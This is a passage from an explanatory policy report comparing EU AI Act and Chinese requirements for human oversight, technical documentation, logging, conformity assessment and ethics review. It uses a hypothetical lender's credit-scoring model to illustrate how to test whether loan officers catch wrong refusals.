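Article 14(5) works like the middle column, since both people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This gives the identified person the most protection but discards more correct matches. That seems right for biometric identification, because acting against an innocent person is usually worse than missing a match. The lender might prefer the last column if it considered both errors equally bad, but wrongly refused applicants would have good reason to object.

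### Checklists and tests

A company could comply with Article 26(2) on paper by naming an officer and filing a training certificate. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough. Bauer argues that regulators can see whether a company appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person would catch an error. The point is sound, although Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

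Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check human oversight. An auditor with a checklist would ask, for instance, whether the overseer knows about automation bias, has had adequate training and has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed and corrected bad outputs.

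Checklists are inexpensive and quickly reveal a missing stop button. But a company can satisfy every item even if its overseers catch no errors. Langer and colleagues add that the list could grow indefinitely, with items on the overseer's skills or the longest permissible shift. Without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

Empirical tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they require time and people who know how to run experiments. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test, since a software update or a new officer could change the result. For some decisions, there is no agreed answer on whether they are errors, because a decision can satisfy one definition of fairness while violating another.

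Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it could miss the most worrying companies, whose paperwork is perfect and whose overseers approve everything. For a system that refuses 300 people a day, it would be safer to require at least a small test whatever the checklist result.

#### A forced-error test for the lender

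AESIA's guide on oversight describes a practical way to test whether people notice errors. The provider builds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and during training. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and give the correct one. AESIA also recommends evaluating people after their training and paying special attention when a new version of the system arrives.

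Suppose four of the lender's officers each review 100 test refusals, ten of which are wrong. Together they reverse 24 of the 40 wrong refusals and 18 of the 360 right ones, so *h* = 60% and *f* = 5%. They appear to pass, because 60% × 10% (6%) is more than 5% × 90% (4.5%). But with so few cases, the true value of *f* could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, and above 6.7% the officers would do more harm than good, so the lender would need a larger test to be confident.

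The share of errors in the test should match the share in real work. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for tools. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test in which half the refusals were wrong would probably make the lender's officers look more alert than they are.

Officers may also try harder when they know they are being tested. Airports address this by inserting fictional images of weapons among the scans of real bags and telling the screener immediately afterwards. AESIA restricts its forced-error mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. The lender might still be able to plant errors only in invented applications and add these to the daily queue, as long as the software blocked any resulting letter or payment.

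### The argument that oversight rules protect flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that by assuming otherwise, the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues). For example, a public body could buy an unreliable model and answer every complaint by pointing to the official who signs its decisions.

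Legal exceptions can add to this incentive. According to Wilson and colleagues, the proposed AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies a reason to claim that one did. The European Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, but the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions can still create a similar incentive.

A related criticism is that overseers are blamed for failures they could not prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers.

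A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows how a human overseer and their employer can share responsibility. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a video on a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Yet federal investigators found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to counter their complacency. The company had also cut its test crews from two people to one. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber's staffing and supervision had made such a lapse likely.

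The AI Act gives overseers some protection because Article 26 places its duties on the deployer. If a lender gave its officer 96 seconds per refusal, a regulator would pursue the lender, although the lender might still discipline the officer. The opinions of China's Supreme People's Court protect overseers less, because they make the decision-maker accountable but leave training largely optional.

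Green's argument does not imply that removing the officer would help, since all 30 wrong refusals would then stand. Green proposes that a public agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The public or its representatives would then review the plan before the agency could adopt it. Under this approach, a failed forced-error test would be a reason not to use the model, whereas under a weaker policy it might only lead to another training course.

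Others want to keep individual overseers but depend on them less. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Analysts in their systemic layer could catch the kind of discrimination that participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment let through, but the analysts could also fail, or managers could ignore their findings.

In a 2023 article, Laux proposed designing institutions on the assumption that overseers are fallible. Democracies do this with public officials, for example by limiting their terms, requiring them to give reasons and assigning important decisions to groups. The lender could end each officer's appointment after a year unless the officer passed a new test, and require a short reason for every reversal.

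The lender could also have a colleague recheck ten randomly chosen upheld refusals a day, without seeing the score or the first officer's decision. If the officers catch 60% of wrong refusals and reverse 5% of right ones, about 4.5% of the refusals they uphold are wrong. Over 20 working days, the 200 rechecked refusals would include about nine of these. If the colleague recognised most of them, the lender could learn which kinds of applicants its officers were still wrongly refusing.

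## Documenting the system and having it reviewed

A regulator inspects the lender long after its developers chose the model's inputs, so the inspection depends heavily on what the developers wrote down at the time. The EU and China both require such records. In both, the company that built a credit model is usually the first to assess it.

### The technical file

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system or puts it into service, and to keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation covers the system's purpose and design, the reasons for the main design choices, the training data, the risks, and the system's accuracy for particular groups. It also contains an assessment of the oversight measures, including those that help deployers interpret the output. The person responsible must sign and date the test reports.

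The lender could write in the oversight section that a qualified officer reviews every refusal. That might pass as complete, because Annex IV sets no minimum score for oversight. But an authority would have figures to check only if the lender also stated that the officer has 96 seconds for each refusal and reported the share of planted errors that officers caught in a test.

The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Small companies may use a simplified form.

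### What the logs can show

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. For the lender, that means keeping records of about 120,000 applications.

The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, defines the traceability that Article 12 is meant to achieve. An authority or the provider should be able to verify from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This aim is narrow, and the lender's log could prove that the right version of the model gave an applicant 572 points without showing whether the refusal was correct or whether the officer opened the file.

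The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. A log could therefore record that 300 refusals went out in one day without any reversals, which might mean that the officer had stopped checking. The draft's contents list has a heading on recording the people who review matches in remote biometric identification, but no similar heading for other systems. The lender should therefore log the officer's decision, the time spent on the file and the explanation on the screen on its own initiative.

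Six months may also be too short. Where harm could be irreversible, the draft requires companies to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. An applicant who lost a flat after a wrong refusal might learn only a year later that the lender had counted a loan twice. The lender has to balance this requirement against the GDPR, which forbids it to keep personal data longer than it needs.

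### Who assesses the system before launch

In a *conformity assessment*, a provider shows that its system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring and most other listed uses, the provider does the assessment alone, and no outsider has to examine the system before it is used. The provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical file, and confirms that it developed the system as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database.

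An insulin pump like the one in AESIA's example would normally go to a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, because medical device law already requires this.

Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission, that cover the Act's technical requirements. If neither exists when the duties begin in December 2027, these providers will need outside review by a notified body. The notified body gets full access to the training and test data, can run its own tests, and may examine the trained model if other checks are not enough.

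A provider that substantially modifies its system has to assess it again. Changes that it planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

### The deployer's impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how their use of a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so it covers the lender. The assessment describes how and how often the lender will use the model, which groups it could harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong.

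On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment, open for comment until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it and report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

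Deployers must complete the assessment before they start using the system, when they have little evidence of how it works in practice. The lender might expect its officers to catch most wrong refusals and discover within a month that they catch few. Deployers must update the assessment when any of its elements changes, so the lender should revisit it after measuring how many wrong refusals its officers catch.

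### Inspection by authorities

For banks and other regulated financial companies, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor. It can obtain the technical file and the provider's training and testing data. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient.

A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on the weights it learned, so its source code reveals little about it. Article 74 expressly mentions code and data but not weights, whereas the rules for notified bodies mention the trained model. A supervisor could get around much of this difficulty by asking the lender to run test applications through the model, as an auditor would when checking explanations.

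Anyone who believes a company has breached the Act can complain to the authority. A refused applicant could do so without knowing how the model works, but would probably depend on the authority's willingness to investigate.

### What following a standard proves

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but only with the requirements that the standard addresses. This *presumption of conformity* spares the provider from having to justify its methods from scratch. An authority can still try to show that the system breaches the Act, and it can order corrections to a fully compliant system that endangers people's rights.

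The first such standard is EN 18286, on quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, the presumption began only on 14 October, when the European Commission's decision citing the standard appeared in the Official Journal.

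EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation, including how it defines and maintains its procedures. It supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, but does not give a presumption that explanations meet Article 13 or that override controls meet Article 14.

Companies may already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI. The European Commission judged the standard unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because its concept of risk and its objectives differ from the Act's.

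The other standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the key standards available by the end of 2026.

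That target now looks out of reach for prEN 18229, which has separate parts on logging, transparency and human oversight. The listing for the logging part forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. EN 18286 was cited 94 days after adoption. At the same pace, the logging part would give a presumption of conformity from about 1 September 2027, three months before the lender's duties begin. The logging part also relies for technical details on an international standard that was not final in June either, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). Public comment on the oversight part closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN.

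If the finished standards prove inadequate, the European Commission could write its own specifications. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

The criteria for reviewing the standards also suggest a limit on what the standards will cover. Tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A requirement for a working stop button fits these criteria more easily than one addressing the lender's main problem, which is that one officer has too many files.

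### The dispute over private standards bodies

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, but their standards can determine in practice what the law requires. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that they face not only technical questions but also "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. One such choice is how often an overseer may miss an error, which determines how many people those errors affect.

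Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors business lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and called for public minutes, disclosure of experts' affiliations, and a requirement that consultants name their clients. It relied on two CJEU rulings that treat harmonised standards as part of EU law and recognise an overriding public interest in access to them.

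The European Commission replied that drafts have no legal effect until it cites them, and that the rulings therefore do not cover minutes and working papers. Its officials attend meetings as observers, it reviews each standard before citing it, and the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. It also rejected adopting the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude AI companies whose expertise is needed.

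The Commission argued that industry does not dominate, citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the independents might include the consultants whose clients the complainant wants disclosed. The argument about expertise is better, since people who have never built a scoring system would struggle to write a test for one. But companies could contribute that expertise and still declare their interests.

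Groups outside industry do have some influence. The consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. An association for small businesses leads the working group for that standard.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the bodies accountable and had reviewed the substance of their work (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more open procedures, and her office published this request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

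The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding. They also leave open a legal question that Anjinho had raised in April in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The CJEU has ruled on access to finished standards but not on access to the agendas, minutes and lists of participants behind them.

### Review by a Chinese ethics committee

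If the lender develops its model in China and the project falls under the ethics review measures, the project leader applies to the company's ethics committee. A company without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre. In Geopolitechs' translation, the application consists of a project plan, an assessment of ethical risks with plans for handling them, and a written commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

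Under the August 2025 draft, applicants were to assess misuse and abuse as well as intended use, according to the translation in *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The final text mentions only the expected application, so the lender's file might leave out the risk that a manager uses credit scores to screen job applicants, though a careful committee could still ask about it.

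At least five members from different fields must attend an ordinary review meeting. The general science ethics rules of 2023, which fill gaps in the AI measures, require committees to include some members from outside the organisation. They also require two-thirds of the members present to agree, which means four votes if five attend. Invited experts may advise but not vote.

The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve it, require changes or reject it, and can extend this deadline in complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal to the same committee, which must decide again within seven working days if the appeal has sufficient grounds. Refused borrowers have no role in this procedure.

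Two members can handle a simplified review if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, or if the change to an approved project is minor. If either member has doubts, or if they disagree, the case goes to a full meeting. The lender's model would be unlikely to qualify for a simplified first review, because losing access to credit is more serious than an everyday risk.

#### Follow-up and expert re-examination

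The committee generally reviews an approved project again at least every 12 months, or at least every six months if it is one of the three kinds that need expert re-examination. The AI Act sets no fixed interval for repeat reviews. It requires providers to monitor their systems after launch, but a system that does not change substantially may never face a second conformity assessment.

In a re-examination, a government department assembles a group of experts to check whether the committee's first opinion was compliant and reasonable. The experts have 30 days to respond, and the committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. A service centre may carry out either the first review or the re-examination of a project, but not both. This rule, which was not in the 2025 draft, prevents a centre from checking its own work.

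#### Traceability

Under Article 15(5) of the Chinese measures, reviewers consider whether logs and similar measures record enough information about the data, algorithms, models and systems at every stage. This covers earlier stages than Article 12 of the AI Act, which concerns events the system records automatically. The lender would need to show which loan records it used for training and who changed the model afterwards. Much of this would be in the European technical file, so the lender could use one well-organised archive for both regimes. The Chinese measures do not set a minimum period for keeping the logs.

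### Algorithm filing and data protection records

China's 2022 rules on algorithm recommendation require some services to file their algorithms with the cyberspace authorities within ten working days of launch. The company submits a self-assessment report and the information it proposes to publish. If the documents are complete, the authorities issue a filing number within 30 working days, and the company must display it.

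The ethics measures do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file, although Geopolitechs' introduction to the measures says they do. The measures link ethics review to filing only through the exception from expert re-examination. The 2022 rules do require these services to have an ethics review system, so officials may well ask about it, but a company should check the current filing instructions before assuming that it needs a certificate.

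The lender's credit model probably needs no algorithm filing, but the Personal Information Protection Law requires a separate assessment before a company uses personal information for automated decisions. The lender must consider whether its use of the data is lawful and necessary, how it affects people, and whether its safeguards match the risk. It must keep the report for at least three years. This duty applies even if the lender bought the model and did no research or development.

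### Who judges, and what they can see

| | EU rules for a credit model | Chinese ethics review | Chinese algorithm filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First judge** | The provider | The company's committee or a service centre | The company, in its self-assessment |
| **Timing** | Before launch | Before the project starts | Within ten working days of launch |
| **Later checks** | Inspection by the financial supervisor at any time | Review every 12 months, or six for listed projects | Supervision by the cyberspace authorities |
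| **Access to the model** | File and data, with source code if necessary | Application file and any further papers requested | Self-assessment report, and more in an inspection |
| **What the public sees** | Database entry with the purpose and a short account of the logic | No duty to publish the decision | Filing number and basic information |

The Chinese ethics committee has an advantage over the European provider's self-assessment because it includes outside members who can vote against the project. The European system has the stronger check afterwards because the supervisor has express powers to obtain data and code. Neither system gives the public much information. The lender's database entry would describe its model in general terms, and its impact assessment would go only to the authority, but public bodies that deploy high-risk systems generally have to publish a summary of their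 assessments.

### The evidence the lender should hold

A lender that operates in the EU and China can use much of the same evidence in both. The table separates results that show how well the system and its overseers work from records that show only that someone completed a step.

| Evidence | EU use | Chinese use | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong and right refusals that officers reverse in a test with planted errors | Articles 14 and 26 | Measures, Article 15(3) | Performance |
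| Officers' results with real, empty and no explanations | Article 13 | Measures, Article 15(4) | Performance |
| Tests of whether explanations are faithful to the model | Article 13 | Measures, Article 15(4) | Performance |
| Approval and error rates for different groups | Annex IV | Measures, Article 15(2) | Performance |
| Timed drill in overriding a refusal, halting a payment and switching to the scorecard | Article 14 | Measures, Article 15(3) | Performance |
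| Logs of scores, explanations and officers' decisions | Article 12 | Measures, Article 15(5) | Performance, but only if someone analyses them |
| Applicants' objections and their outcomes | GDPR and credit law | Personal Information Protection Law | Performance, in part |
| Technical file or ethics application | Article 11 | Measures, Article 12 | Procedure, apart from the test results in it |
| Impact assessments | Article 27 | Personal Information Protection Law | Procedure |
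| Quality management records under EN 18286 | Article 17 | Supporting evidence | Procedure |
| Declaration of conformity and registration | Articles 47 and 49 | None | Procedure |
| Ethics committee's decisions and follow-up reviews | Supporting evidence | Measures, Articles 16 and 17 | Procedure |
| Officers' appointments and training certificates | Article 26 | Banking rule on human review, if it applies | Procedure |

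Applicants' objections reveal only some of the mistakes because many people who were wrongly refused never object. If five of the day's 30 wrongly refused applicants object and the lender corrects all five decisions, its complaints record looks perfect even though 25 mistakes remain.

Procedural records are still useful because an authority cannot rely on a claim that officers catch 60% of wrong refusals unless it knows who ran the test, on which version of the model and with which cases. For each result, the lender should therefore record the date, the model version, the number of cases and the name of the person responsible. It should keep failed tests as well as successful ones.

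Test results also go out of date sooner than certificates. Suppose the lender raises its cutoff from 580 to 590 points. In the EU, it needs no new conformity assessment if it planned for such changes in its first one, and in China two committee members might approve the change under the simplified procedure. But the officers would now also be reviewing the refusals of everyone who scored between 580 and 589. The lender would have to repeat the planted-error test with some of those applicants to see whether its officers still caught 60% of the mistakes.
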